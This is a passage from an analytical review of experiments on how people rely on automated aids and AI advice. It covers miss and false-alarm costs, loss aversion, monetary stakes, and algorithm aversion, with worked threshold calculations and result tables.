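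The effect may not be reliable. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, varied the errors of a 95%-reliable aid in simulated baggage screening and found no evidence that its false alarms harmed people's performance more than its misses did.

### Searching for weapons and fruit

In the experiments so far, the pay treated both errors alike. Lacson, Gonzalez and Madhavan (2008), in *Framing and Context Effects in Visual Search Training*, made misses expensive. Their 90 participants had no automated aid. They searched either X-ray images of luggage for a weapon or pictures of vegetables for a piece of fruit, and 20% of the images contained a target. The experimenters used three pay schemes:

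| Pay scheme | Target found | Miss | False alarm | Correct "nothing there" | Actual cost ratio | Ratio implied by behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss-focused | +50 | −350 | −24 | +1 | 16 | 1.43 |
| Hit-focused | +350 | −50 | −24 | +1 | 16 | 0.85 |
| Equal | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | 0.72 |

In the first two schemes, finding a target instead of missing it is worth 400 points, and correctly passing a harmless image instead of raising a false alarm is worth 25. Both schemes therefore have a cost ratio of 16 and an action threshold of 5.9%. They differ only in whether the large number is described as a loss or a gain.

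Lacson and colleagues measured how much evidence participants demanded before reporting a target. The last column shows the ratios implied by the training averages and the 20% prevalence. The miss-focused group came closest to the optimum, as the experimenters had predicted, but still behaved as if a miss were only 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm, when it was 16 times as bad. In the hit-focused group, a sixteenfold cost ratio made no statistically detectable difference compared with equal pay.

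Loss aversion predicts the gap between the miss-focused and hit-focused groups. A λ of 2 doubles the penalties but leaves the rewards unchanged, so the felt cost ratio is 15.3 under the miss-focused scheme and 9.2 under the hit-focused one. The first is 1.7 times the second, and the implied ratios in the table differ by the same factor. The match is this close partly by luck, since the sampling error allows any λ from about 1.1 to 3.9. Loss aversion does not explain why both groups' implied ratios were so far below 16.

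The miss-focused group's greater caution also didn't help them find more weapons or fruit. They were worse at telling targets from clutter, with an average sensitivity (d′, the standard measure in signal detection theory) of 1.94 against 2.31 in the hit-focused group. Combined with the groups' response bias, these figures suggest that both groups found a little over two thirds of the targets, but the miss-focused group raised false alarms on about 7% of harmless images and the hit-focused group on about 3%. Lacson and colleagues suspect that some participants reported targets they hadn't seen to avoid the large penalty.

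The kind of search mattered about as much as the loss framing. Participants looking for weapons had an implied ratio of 1.29, against 0.72 for those looking for fruit. The two searches used different images, which might have affected the result, but participants were about equally good at both during training. The more serious setting seems to have made people more willing to report a target, even though the pay was the same.

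### What a warning is worth

People also have to decide whether a warning system is worth having and how many false alarms they would accept in exchange for fewer misses. Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) studied these decisions in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, with 207 subjects at the University of Arkansas. Each started with $25 and would lose $20 if the computer drew a black ball, unless they had paid $5 for protection.

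If p is the chance of a black ball, going unprotected costs $20 · p on average, while protection always costs $5. The two are equal at p = 5/20, so a subject who minimises average cost buys protection when p is above 25%. Needless protection wastes $5, and an unprotected loss costs $15 more than protection would have, so the cost ratio is 3 and the general formula for the action threshold gives the same answer, p* = 5/(5 + 15).

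Loss aversion shouldn't move this threshold if subjects count from the $25 they were given, because every outcome is then either no change or a loss, and λ cancels. The rest of prospect theory hardly moves it either. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameter values, diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting almost offset each other, and the threshold is 25.2%. The subjects' choices were reasonably close to this. When they knew the chance and had no warning, 13% of them bought protection when the chance was 10%, and 70% did when it was 30%. If they had instead counted from what they would have after paying for protection, a λ of 2 would have lowered the threshold to 14%, and most should have bought protection when the chance was 15%, but only 30% did.

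The warnings came from a group of cartoon gremlins, one of which, picked at random, announced the colour of the ball. Honest gremlins told the truth, some gremlins always said "black", and others always said "white". The subjects could see how many of each there were, so they could work out the error rates. Let f be the false-alarm rate, m the miss rate, c the cost of protection and L the loss. For someone who minimises average cost, the warning is worth

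min(c, pL) − [p(1 − m)c + (1 − p)fc + pmL],

or nothing if that is negative. The first term is the cost of the better choice without a warning. The bracket contains the costs of following the warning: protection after correct flags, protection after false alarms, and losses after misses.

In one example, the chance of a black ball is 20%, and there are five gremlins, three honest and one of each of the other two kinds, so both error rates are 20%. Without a warning, going unprotected costs $4 on average, less than the $5 for protection. With the warning, correct flags cost 0.2 · 0.8 · $5, false alarms cost 0.8 · 0.2 · $5, and misses cost 0.2 · 0.2 · $20. Each comes to $0.80, for a total of $2.40, so the warning is worth $1.60.

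By the same formula, as long as the warning is worth something, raising the false-alarm rate by ten percentage points reduces its value by 0.1 · (1 − p) · c, and raising the miss rate by ten points reduces it by 0.1 · p · (L − c).

| Chance of a black ball | Value lost per 10 points of false alarms | Value lost per 10 points of misses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.45 | $0.15 |
| 20% | $0.40 | $0.30 |
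| 30% | $0.35 | $0.45 |
| 50% | $0.25 | $0.75 |

When 10% of draws are dangerous, the false-alarm rate matters three times as much as the miss rate, even though a miss costs three times as much as a false alarm, because there are nine safe draws for every dangerous one. At this rate of danger, a warning that never misses but raises a false alarm on half of all safe draws is worthless.

### What the subjects paid

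The subjects stated the most they would pay for each warning, up to $5. The computer then drew a random price, and they bought the warning if the price was no higher than their bid, so they had no reason to understate its value. Their bids were about right on average, but only 22% were within 50 cents of the warning's calculated value. They tended to bid too much for poor warnings and too little for good ones. When the chance of a black ball was 10% or 20%, they bid an average of $0.61 too much for warnings whose only errors were false alarms.

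Ugarov and colleagues then estimated how much bids fell as the expected cost of each error rose. Among risk-neutral subjects with fairly accurate beliefs, each extra dollar of false-alarm costs lowered bids by only about 42 cents when black balls were rare, though they gave misses their full weight. When black balls were common, each extra dollar of miss costs lowered bids by about 63 cents. Subjects therefore underreacted to each type of error when it mattered most.

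A general fear of misses can't produce that reversal. Ugarov and colleagues conclude that many subjects treated both error rates as a single measure of unreliability. Raising either error rate by ten percentage points lowered bids by about the same amount, whatever the chance of a black ball. Asked how they had decided when to buy protection, 70 of 206 subjects mentioned the number or presence of dishonest gremlins. One bought protection whenever there was a dishonest gremlin of either kind.

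The subjects' decisions after a warning are further evidence. The table shows the average chance of a black ball after each output and the share of subjects who bought protection.

| Errors the warning could make | Chance after an all-clear | Bought protection | Chance after a flag | Bought protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5% | 100% | 83% |
| Misses only | 12% | 24% | 100% | 86% |
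| False alarms only | 0% | 28% | 51% | 81% |
| Both | 11% | 41% | 54% | 88% |

If a warning system can err only by raising false alarms, its all-clears are always right. Yet 28% of subjects paid for protection after such an all-clear, compared with 5% when every gremlin was honest. Subjects put the chance of a black ball at 21% on average, although it was zero. When the system could err only by missing black balls, its alarms were always right, but subjects put the chance of a black ball after an alarm at only about 62%.

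The two misunderstandings are similar but affect behaviour very differently. A belief of 21% is just below the 25% threshold, so many people's beliefs will exceed it and they will buy protection, whereas a belief of 62% is far enough above it that most people still act on the flag. This could explain the old finding that false alarms make people distrust all-clears while misses don't change how they respond to flags. The explanation requires only some confusion about error rates and a threshold well below 50%, not a special fear of misses.

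Ugarov and colleagues considered other explanations for the bids. The pattern remained after accounting for differences in risk aversion. Probability weighting could explain the result for rare black balls but not for common ones. They concede that a mixture of risk attitudes and probability weighting could make the two error rates look equally important by chance. That mixture wouldn't explain why false alarms changed beliefs about all-clears that were certain to be right.

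### Words and numbers

These results contrast oddly with those of Wiczorek and Meyer. In their study, students became more suspicious of all-clears when the experimenters mentioned cancer, even though a miss cost no more than before. The subjects in Arkansas knew to the dollar what each error would cost them, but their bids only partly reflected it.

One way to reconcile the two is that people already associate the word "cancer" with the judgement that missing it is terrible, whereas they have to multiply a cost in dollars by an error rate and a prevalence before they can use it. The subjects in Arkansas handled the 3-to-1 cost ratio fairly well when they knew the chance of a loss, but struggled when they had to work it out from error rates. If radiologists are similar, telling them that 0.6% of cleared patients have a tumour should help more than telling them that the AI has a sensitivity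 and specificity of 90%. Ugarov and colleagues likewise recommend finding clearer ways to present error rates, and cite research in which medical professionals made better decisions when they saw expected frequencies.

But arithmetic can't be the whole problem. Lacson's participants knew the pay for every outcome and got feedback on hundreds of images, yet they still behaved as if the two errors were about equally bad. When the large number was a reward, a sixteenfold cost ratio changed their behaviour less than searching for weapons instead of fruit did.

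The contrast between words and numbers also rests on experiments that measured different things. Wiczorek and Meyer did not vary the costs, while Ugarov and colleagues kept the cost ratio at 3 and used a deliberately neutral setting. A direct test would give everyone the same aid, vary both the description and the cost ratio, and compare how much each affects whether people check all-clears.

### How much is general underuse?

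People might also re-check an aid because they trust their own eyes too much. In *Leaving money on the table*, Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) had 127 participants look for a signal with and without a diagnostic aid, and compared their performance with the best possible use of the aid. The participants always fell short, and by the most when the aid was most reliable and the task was hardest, which is when the aid could have helped them most.

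The study's supplement, *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, sets the standard on the assumption that both errors cost the same. It includes an approximation for the best sensitivity a person and an aid can reach together:

d′ together = √(d′_person² + d′_aid² − 0.3 · d′_person · d′_aid).

Suppose that signals are present half the time, that the aid is right 93% of the time, and that a person working alone is right 69% of the time. The aid's sensitivity is then about 2.95 and the person's about 1, and the formula gives 2.97 for the pair, or about 93% correct. This person adds almost nothing and should nearly always accept the aid's output. A person who is right 84% of the time alone could reach about 95% with the aid, so it would be worthwhile for them to overrule it sometimes.

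Bartlett found the same kind of underuse with a 93%-reliable aid, and showing its output as confidence ratings, likelihood ratios or verbal descriptions didn't correct it. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, participants came close to the optimum only with an aid that was right 60% of the time, because largely ignoring such an aid is nearly the right thing to do. The bidders in Arkansas were similarly insensitive to quality, bidding too much for poor warnings and too little for good ones.

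Underuse should make people doubt flags as well as all-clears, so it may explain some of the re-checking in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment, but not why the cancer description affected all-clears more. The Arkansas experiment gives a rough estimate of the size of underuse. When every gremlin was honest, 5% of subjects bought protection after an all-clear and 17% failed to buy it after a flag, so ignoring a perfect signal led to more unprotected losses than needless protection. If that 5% is the background rate for all-clears, it accounts for less than a fifth of the 28% who paid for protection after an all-clear that could not have been wrong.

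## Experiments that raised the stakes and disagreed

Experimenters usually offer people more money to get them to take a laboratory task seriously. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), which models overreliance as a way of saving effort, states the usual assumption that money increases effort and effort can improve performance. If so, people with more at stake should examine an AI's advice more closely, follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

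Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, first found a small benefit from raising the stakes, but found no consistent benefit in a larger experiment. Johnson (2025), in *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?*, found that higher stakes increased overreliance. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, found that people with money at stake asked for AI advice less and overrode it more.

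### Two measures of reliance

Haduong and Smith used a procedure in which a person judges a case alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. They took two measures from earlier work by Max Schemmer and colleagues. Both measures count only the cases where the person's initial answer differs from the AI's advice. In a yes-or-no task, exactly one of those two answers is right.

relative AI reliance = (switches to the AI when it was right) / (disagreements in which the AI was right)

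relative self-reliance = (own answers kept when the AI was wrong) / (disagreements in which the AI was wrong)

Higher is better for both scores, but they have to be read together. Somebody who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. Somebody who can't tell good advice from bad, and switches in 30% of disagreements, scores 30% and 70% on average. Such a person's scores add up to 100% on average, however often they switch. A total above 100% therefore shows some ability to tell good advice from bad, while a rise in one score and an equal fall in the other shows only a change in how often the person defers to the AI.

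Explanations can cause this kind of shift. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only pointed to important features, but to lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. People seem to have become more willing to follow the AI, whether or not it was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the two measures together as one of three main approaches to appropriate reliance, and notes that there is little research on how valid any of the approaches is across domains.

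For medical decisions, the main problem is that the measures combine flags and all-clears. A radiologist who fears misses might give in to 90% of the flags they disagree with but only 30% of the all-clears. If both kinds of disagreement are equally common and the radiologist can't tell which advice is right, the scores are 60% and 40%. A colleague with no particular fear of misses, who gives in 60% of the time to either output, gets the same scores. The measures also ignore cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. If a radiologist overlooks a tumour and the AI gives an all-clear, that miss affects neither score.

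### Fake hotel reviews

Haduong and Smith asked people to judge, with advice from an AI, whether hotel reviews were genuine or fakes written by paid crowdworkers. People judge about 55% of reviews correctly without help. The first version of the paper, from October 2024, analysed 85 people in one experiment and 76 in a second that added explanations of the advice. The advice was wrong on half the reviews. Some people received a flat payment, while others lost $0.80 or $0.10 from a bonus for each error. Higher stakes seemed to improve people's use of the advice, with or without explanations. But the effects were tiny, accuracy didn't change, and measured risk aversion didn't predict reliance.

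Haduong and Smith later replaced this with a larger study of 302 people, and the benefit mostly disappeared. Each person judged 24 reviews, eight under each of three pay schemes. The standard scheme paid $0.50 for a correct answer. The loss scheme also took away $0.80 for a wrong answer. The third scheme paid $0.50 only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. One group saw the AI's advice without an explanation, another with the influential words highlighted, and the last with a short justification written by ChatGPT.

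Under the loss scheme, people spent 40% longer on their first judgement and 10% longer considering the advice. The extra time did not reliably improve their use of it:

| Explanation | Relative AI reliance under the loss scheme | Relative self-reliance under the loss scheme |
|---|---|---|
| None | Little change | Down 6% |
| Highlighted words | Up | No change |
| ChatGPT's justification | Down 5% | Down 8% |

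Only the 8% fall was statistically significant (p = 0.016 after correction for multiple comparisons). Accuracy after advice was 55% under both the standard and the loss scheme, but this figure may be unreliable. Haduong and Smith print identical accuracies for all three groups but state that ChatGPT's justifications raised accuracy significantly, so at least some of the printed figures must be wrong.

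The time limit did more damage. People rushed, taking 20 seconds on average when they had 30, and both measures fell significantly in the group with ChatGPT's justifications. Haduong and Smith attribute this to heavier dependence on the AI, which a few participants admitted to. But heavier dependence alone should have raised relative AI reliance. Since both measures fell, people had become worse at telling good advice from bad.

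The paper's statistical model links pressure to lower self-reliance, by an estimated factor of 0.85 (plausible range 0.72 to 0.99). But a single pressure variable covers both the loss scheme and the time limit, so the model can't show how much the threat of losing money contributed.

The individual scores are also very noisy. The AI judged four of the eight reviews under each scheme correctly, and people's first judgements were barely better than chance. Each person's relative AI reliance under a given scheme is therefore calculated from only about two reviews, as is their relative self-reliance.

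More effort was unlikely to help much on this task anyway. An AI that is right half the time on an evenly split yes-or-no question provides no information, so always following it gives 50% accuracy. People could benefit from the advice only by recognising when it was right, but most had little idea how to tell a fake review from a real one, and several admitted to guessing.

Loss aversion also does not predict that people would change their answers, since both errors cost the same. The threat of a loss could only make them try harder or worry more. And the sums were far below the roughly $40 at which Zeif and Yechiam began to find loss aversion.

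The loss scheme changed the pay itself, so it was not pure loss framing either. The difference in pay between a right and a wrong answer grew from $0.50 to $1.30. Someone with 55% accuracy would lose 8.5 cents per review on average and need about 62% accuracy to break even. But Haduong and Smith guaranteed everyone $20 an hour, which softened the threat for anyone who took the guarantee into account.

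The study measured risk aversion in two ways, and the results contradicted each other. A personality questionnaire classed 65% of participants as risk loving, while choices between lotteries classed 70% as risk averse. Participants who were more risk averse on either measure had lower relative AI reliance, but neither measure predicted self-reliance or accuracy. In the first version, risk aversion didn't predict reliance at all. Neither result is much evidence about loss aversion, because every lottery prize was a gain, between $0.10 and $3.85.

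In *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions*, a 2025 dissertation that includes this study, Haduong concludes that pressure can both improve and worsen how people take advice. The estimates fit that conclusion, though most of the changes under the loss scheme are too small to distinguish from chance.

### Invented creatures and a deadly disease

Johnson wanted a diagnostic task that people without medical training could learn quickly but not easily master. Participants examined "X-rays" of invented creatures and diagnosed them with an AI's help. They could earn a bonus based on their accuracy over the whole session. The disease was mild and the bonus £1.50 in the low-stakes group, compared with a life-threatening disease and a £4.50 bonus in the high-stakes group.

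The analysis covered 52 people. Those in the high-stakes group took longer to decide but followed wrong advice more often. Johnson described this in the first version of the paper as a loss of "healthy distrust". The relation between decision time and overreliance also differed between the two groups.

People may take longer to decide because they are checking the AI's advice, or because they are unsure, and they may then accept the advice because they are still unsure. A longer decision therefore isn't necessarily a more independent one. Haduong and Smith suggest that their loss scheme made people analyse more before deciding, but the 40% increase in time could also reflect doubt.

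The disease story may also change how participants weigh the two kinds of error. Suppose a participant sees a flag and thinks there is a 20% chance that the creature is ill. If only the bonus matters, the threshold for answering "ill" is 50%, so the participant should answer "healthy". But if missing a deadly disease seems ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 9.1% and the participant should answer "ill". If the flag is wrong, that answer counts as overreliance, even though it was reasonable given how the participant weighed the errors. The same participant should also be more suspicious of all-clears, and so overrely on them less. We would need separate results for flags and all-clears to see whether this happened.

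Wiczorek and Meyer's cancer description made students re-check all-clears more than flags. The students could pay a small fee for a longer look at the image, so their suspicion led to better information, whereas someone who only stares longer at the same image may learn little from it.

Johnson's manipulation may also not have worked as intended, since the two groups did not differ in how important they rated the task. Perhaps the ratings were too crude to detect a real difference, or people responded to the money without finding the task more important. Chance could also be the explanation in a sample this small. If the 52 people were split evenly, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a psychological effect.

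### Saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia and colleagues let participants decline to answer any question, an option the other experiments lacked. In five experiments with 3,132 participants in total, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. They chose details that the language model in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

In the first two experiments, which offered no money for accuracy, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. With AI advice available on request, these figures fell to 6% and 3%.

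The other three experiments added stakes for half the participants, who gained $0.10 for a correct answer, lost $0.10 for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". In the 812-person experiment, participants learned the payment rule once, before they started. In the 843-person experiment, they saw a reminder with every question. The 853-person experiment kept the reminders but displayed the AI's advice automatically.

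| Experiment | AI advice | "I don't know", no stakes | "I don't know", stakes | Correct, no stakes | Correct, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule explained once | None | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Rule explained once | On request | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| Reminders | None | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| Reminders | On request | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| Reminders | Automatic | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

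In the last experiment, the groups without AI declined to answer 35% of questions when there were no stakes and 39% when there were, and got 27% right in both cases.

Raising the stakes reduced requests for advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six questions when participants heard the rule once, and from 5.27 to 4.53 when they saw reminders. When participants could not avoid the advice, raising the stakes doubled the share of correct answers. The advice was usually wrong and of the same quality in both groups, so more people must have overridden it when the stakes were higher.

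Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether participants consulted other sources, so some may have looked up the answers. But if people had simply used a search engine more when the stakes were higher, accuracy without AI should have improved too, and in the two experiments with reminders it did not.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI advice would weaken the effect of stakes on people's willingness to say "I don't know", but found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments. Higher stakes somewhat increased that willingness, but AI advice reduced it far more. Even with reminders, people who could ask the AI did so on three quarters of the questions.

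In the experiment with reminders, participants with stakes and AI got 16% of the questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. That amounts to an average loss of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for those without AI and nothing for anyone who declined every question.

Unlike the other two designs, this one gives loss aversion a direct role. If q is the chance that an answer is correct, a person who weights losses by λ should answer only when

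q · $0.10 > (1 − q) · λ · $0.10,

or q > λ / (1 + λ).

The confidence required to answer is 50% with no loss aversion and 67% with a λ of 2. In the experiment where they explained the rule once, Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants how confident they were. Participants with stakes but no AI averaged 37.7 out of 100, yet declined only 21% of the questions. Their confidence in the answers they gave averaged at most about 48, even if they reported zero confidence whenever they declined. If we read the ratings as probabilities, many people took bets that they expected to lose, the opposite of what loss aversion predicts. They may not have cared much about sums of ten cents.

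Participants with both stakes and AI had an average confidence of 73.5, which is high enough to justify answering even with a λ of 2. Their mistake was overconfidence, since they were right only 17% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. The ratings fit a simpler explanation, that the AI raises people's confidence without changing the threshold. If that is right, larger penalties would help only if they made people question the advice. Making people more reluctant to gamble would do little, because they already think they are likely to be right.

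### Which differences could explain the conflict?

| Study | People analysed | Change in stakes | Effect of higher stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haduong and Smith, first version | 85, and 76 with explanations | Flat pay against a bonus that shrank with each error | Slightly better use of advice, same accuracy |
| Haduong and Smith, larger study | 302 | From $0.50 to $1.30 between a right and a wrong answer | Slower decisions, no consistent benefit |
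| Johnson | 52 | From £1.50 to £4.50 per session, with a deadlier disease | Slower decisions, more overreliance |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | 2,508 in the three experiments with stakes | From nothing to $0.20 between a right and a wrong answer | Fewer requests for advice, more overriding |

Marcoccia and colleagues used the smallest sums per decision and found the clearest improvement, so the size of the payment doesn't explain the pattern. Their baseline offered no incentive, whereas Haduong and Smith's standard scheme already paid for accuracy. Introducing a small payment may matter more than adding a larger amount to an existing one.

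The AI's accuracy explains part of the difference in results. When advice is almost always wrong, making people more suspicious of it will improve their answers, even if they are no better at judging advice. If the AI had been right 90% of the time, the same suspicion could have made their answers worse. In Haduong and Smith's task, general suspicion would have raised self-reliance and lowered AI reliance by similar amounts, with little effect on accuracy. But self-reliance fell in two of the three groups under the loss scheme, so general suspicion can't account for both sets of results.

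People's own knowledge probably matters too. Someone who vaguely remembers a film can check the AI's answer against that memory, and higher stakes may encourage them to do so. This would explain why higher stakes improved accuracy with AI but, in the experiments with reminders, not without it. The stakes would have made people more willing to trust their memories without improving the memories themselves. Few participants had comparable knowledge about fake reviews. Johnson's task was learnable, so by this reasoning higher stakes should have helped at least some of its participants, but overreliance rose instead.

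Feedback can't explain the difference between the film questions and the hotel reviews. Haduong and Smith gave feedback only on two practice reviews, to keep people's trust in the AI constant. Marcoccia and colleagues gave no feedback between questions. In both studies, people had little chance to learn how often the AI was wrong. Radiologists do learn about some of their errors, but often much later.

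Paying for each decision makes the cost of an error more obvious than a bonus for the whole session does. The film experiments offer some support for this, because stakes had a larger effect on requests for advice when people saw reminders. But the experiment with reminders also dropped the confidence ratings, so the reminders may not fully explain the larger effect. A session bonus might explain why Johnson found no improvement, but it doesn't explain why overreliance increased.

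If I had to choose one difference, I would take sample size most seriously, but readers should not have to rely on a guess about it.

Haduong and Smith's fake-review study shows why sample size matters. The benefit they first found came from 161 people across two experiments, and it mostly disappeared with 302 people. They had also changed the design and the pay, so the larger sample may not be the only reason. Johnson's result comes from a third as many people as those first two experiments, and it needs a larger replication before it can count as evidence that high stakes cause overreliance.

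The effects of other differences can't be separated because no experiment varied them one at a time. Johnson changed the money and the story together, so either could have caused the effect. Haduong and Smith's participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas Marcoccia and colleagues' participants could ask for advice first and could also decline to answer. Any of these features might change how people respond to stakes.

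### Equal pay for both errors

None of these pay schemes charged more for a miss than for a false alarm. Haduong and Smith deducted $0.80 whether people accepted a fake review or rejected a genuine one. Johnson's bonus depended on overall accuracy, so missing a disease reduced it as much as diagnosing one that wasn't there. The film questions had no misses or false alarms, and every wrong answer cost $0.10. The experiments therefore tested the size of the stakes, not the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm. Where there were two kinds of error, the pay set that ratio at 1 and the action threshold at 50%, however much money was involved. Only Johnson's story about a deadly disease might have led participants to weigh the two errors differently.

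This limits what we can conclude about radiology from the results, because whether a change in behaviour is an improvement can depend on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose that higher stakes make radiologists follow more flags, so that they catch 5 more tumours but raise 20 more false alarms. If both errors are equally harmful, their performance is worse, because they make 15 more errors overall. If a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the change prevents 50 units of harm and causes 20, so it is an improvement.

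A small change to the fake-review experiment would test directly whether people respond to the cost ratio. Participants would receive all their money in advance and earn nothing extra for correct answers. One group would lose $0.44 for any error, while the other would lose $0.80 for accepting a fake and $0.08 for rejecting a genuine review. Someone who made both errors equally often would lose the same amount in either group. But to minimize expected losses, the first group should call a review fake when the probability that it is fake exceeds 50%, and the second when it exceeds 9.1%. If people respond to the cost ratio, the second group should follow the AI more often when it labels a review fake and less often when it labels one genuine. If they respond only to the size of the stakes, the two groups should behave alike.

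## Choosing an AI or a person when errors cost money

In the experiments so far, the researchers decided whether participants had an AI available, but a hospital has to decide this for itself. This choice is cruder than following or overruling a single recommendation, because anyone who hands over the whole task accepts both the AI's flags and its all-clears.

Much of the research on this choice concerns algorithm aversion, a term Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) introduced for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Their participants were especially reluctant to choose the algorithm after watching it forecast, even if they had seen it beat the human, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) also describe "softer" forms, in which people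 prefer human judgement without clear evidence about which is better.

The soft form may not be aversion, since someone who chooses a doctor over a program may simply believe that doctors read scans better. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates such beliefs from a dislike of using algorithms, however good they are. Participants in Antoniou's online experiment rated answers to economic questions and did not systematically favour the human ones. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, surveys six years of experiments and finds that people underuse good systems in some settings and rely too much on poor ones in others.

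### Money taken from an endowment

Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, tested whether loss framing reduces algorithm aversion. Participants could delegate a task to a human assistant or to an AI. When they earned money for good performance, they strongly preferred the human, even with evidence that the AI did the task better. When they started with a sum of money and lost part of it for poor performance, they delegated to the human and the AI at similar rates. The result held across several studies that varied the complexity of the task and the size of the incentives.

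Bockstedt and Buckman attribute the effect to situational awareness, a term from research on pilots and other operators for noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. They provide evidence that loss framing increases this awareness and that the awareness drives the effect. Presumably people who might lose money pay closer attention to how well each assistant performs and rely less on a habitual preference for people.

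That can't be the full explanation. If the AI has the better record, participants who look closely at the record should prefer the AI. Participants who still give half their delegated work to the weaker assistant lose money by doing so.

A tie can also arise because people may come to like the AI more or the human less. The journal's *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes participants as becoming more open to the AI. But it also summarises an experiment by Kormylo and colleagues (2025) in which people who risked betrayal rejected advice from human experts but not from algorithms. Rejecting the experts' advice cut their earnings by 20%. Fear of a loss might therefore make a human assistant less attractive without improving people's opinion of the AI.

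### Earned money at risk

Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024), in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, expected loss framing to reduce algorithm aversion and found the opposite. Their 200 participants, students at Ostfalia University in Germany, first did 50 rounds of a tedious coding task so that they would regard the pay as their own. They then chose either a robo-adviser (an investment algorithm) or a human expert to make an investment decision for them.

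Half the students earned €5 for the coding task, received it as a banknote, and then had a 30% chance of losing €3 with the algorithm or a 40% chance with the expert. The other half earned €2 and had a 70% chance of gaining €3 with the algorithm or a 60% chance with the expert. Everyone finished with either €2 or €5, and in both groups the average was €4.10 with the algorithm and €3.80 with the expert.

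Among students who could lose money, 23% chose the expert, compared with 9% of those who could gain money (p = 0.007). With 100 students in each group, the true difference could be from about 4 to 24 percentage points.

Loss aversion can't explain this. Let D be the amount a student would pay to avoid using an algorithm, g the difference between the human's failure rate and the algorithm's, and L the money that depends on success. The student should choose the human only if

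D > g · λ · L,

where λ is 1 for gains. With g = 0.1 and L = €3, the student must dislike the algorithm by more than 30 cents in the gain version. With a λ of 2, the figure in the loss version is 60 cents, so fewer students should choose the human. Probability weighting hardly matters, since with the 1992 medians it shrinks the ten-point gap to about six points in both versions. If Zeif and Yechiam are right that people show no loss aversion over such small sums, the framing should have made no difference.

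So either D rose when money was at risk, or some students doubted the stated percentages but acted on that doubt only when they could lose money. Bizer and colleagues suggest that losing earned money seems more serious than missing a gain, and that algorithm aversion increases as outcomes become more serious. But this doesn't explain why a more serious outcome should make the riskier option attractive.

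Participants' initial preferences also differed greatly between the two experiments. Bockstedt and Buckman's participants strongly preferred the human under gain framing, while 91% of the German students chose the algorithm, which left little aversion to remove. In both cases, loss framing moved choices closer to an even split. Perhaps it makes people less sure of whatever they would otherwise have chosen. That is a guess, but it would explain both results, and greater attention to performance would not. By contrast, Lin and colleagues (2023), whose work Bizer and colleagues discuss, found that the difference between gains and losses affected trust in human recommendations but not in a computer's.

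### A hospital manager's choice

Serious consequences for other people are separate from the effect on one's own pay. In a November 2020 experiment reported in *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion* (2021), Filiz, Judek and colleagues asked 143 Ostfalia students to imagine managing a business and choose whether an algorithm or human experts would provide its service. The journal version is *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* (2023). Each student saw one of six services, and in every case the algorithm had a 70% chance of success and the experts 60%. A draw from a pack of ten cards decided whether the service succeeded. Students received €2 for taking part and another €4 if it did, so choosing the experts cost them 40 cents on average.

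| Service | Students | Average seriousness (0–10) | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 24 | 9.4 | 54% |
| Driving passengers | 25 | 8.9 | 52% |
| Analysing criminal case files | 22 | 8.7 | 45% |
| Selecting recipes | 23 | 7.9 | 61% |
| Matching people for dates | 24 | 6.3 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 25 | 5.5 | 76% |

In the three services with potentially serious consequences, 50.7% of students chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8% in the three with trivial ones (p = 0.014). Each extra point of seriousness lowered the probability of choosing the algorithm by 3.9 percentage points. Filiz and colleagues had expected people to think harder about serious decisions and so choose the algorithm more often. They call the result a tragedy because people were most likely to avoid the algorithm, the better option, when doing so could cause the most harm.

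But the services differ in much more than seriousness. The 2021 paper treated seriousness as the only difference between the two groups, while the 2023 version notes that complexity, moral concerns and familiarity could also matter. It also tests all ten ways of dividing the six services into two groups of three. The serious–trivial division produced the largest gap, followed by the division between services that algorithms already commonly provided and those they did not (68% against 53%, p = 0.056). With only six services, these explanations are hard to distinguish.

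Another possible explanation is how personal a task feels. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* reports a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants, which found that people prefer AI only when they consider it more capable and see no need for personal treatment. It gives medical decisions as an example of a task that feels personal. That could explain the MRI result, but 18 of 24 students chose the algorithm for dating, which is surely personal too.

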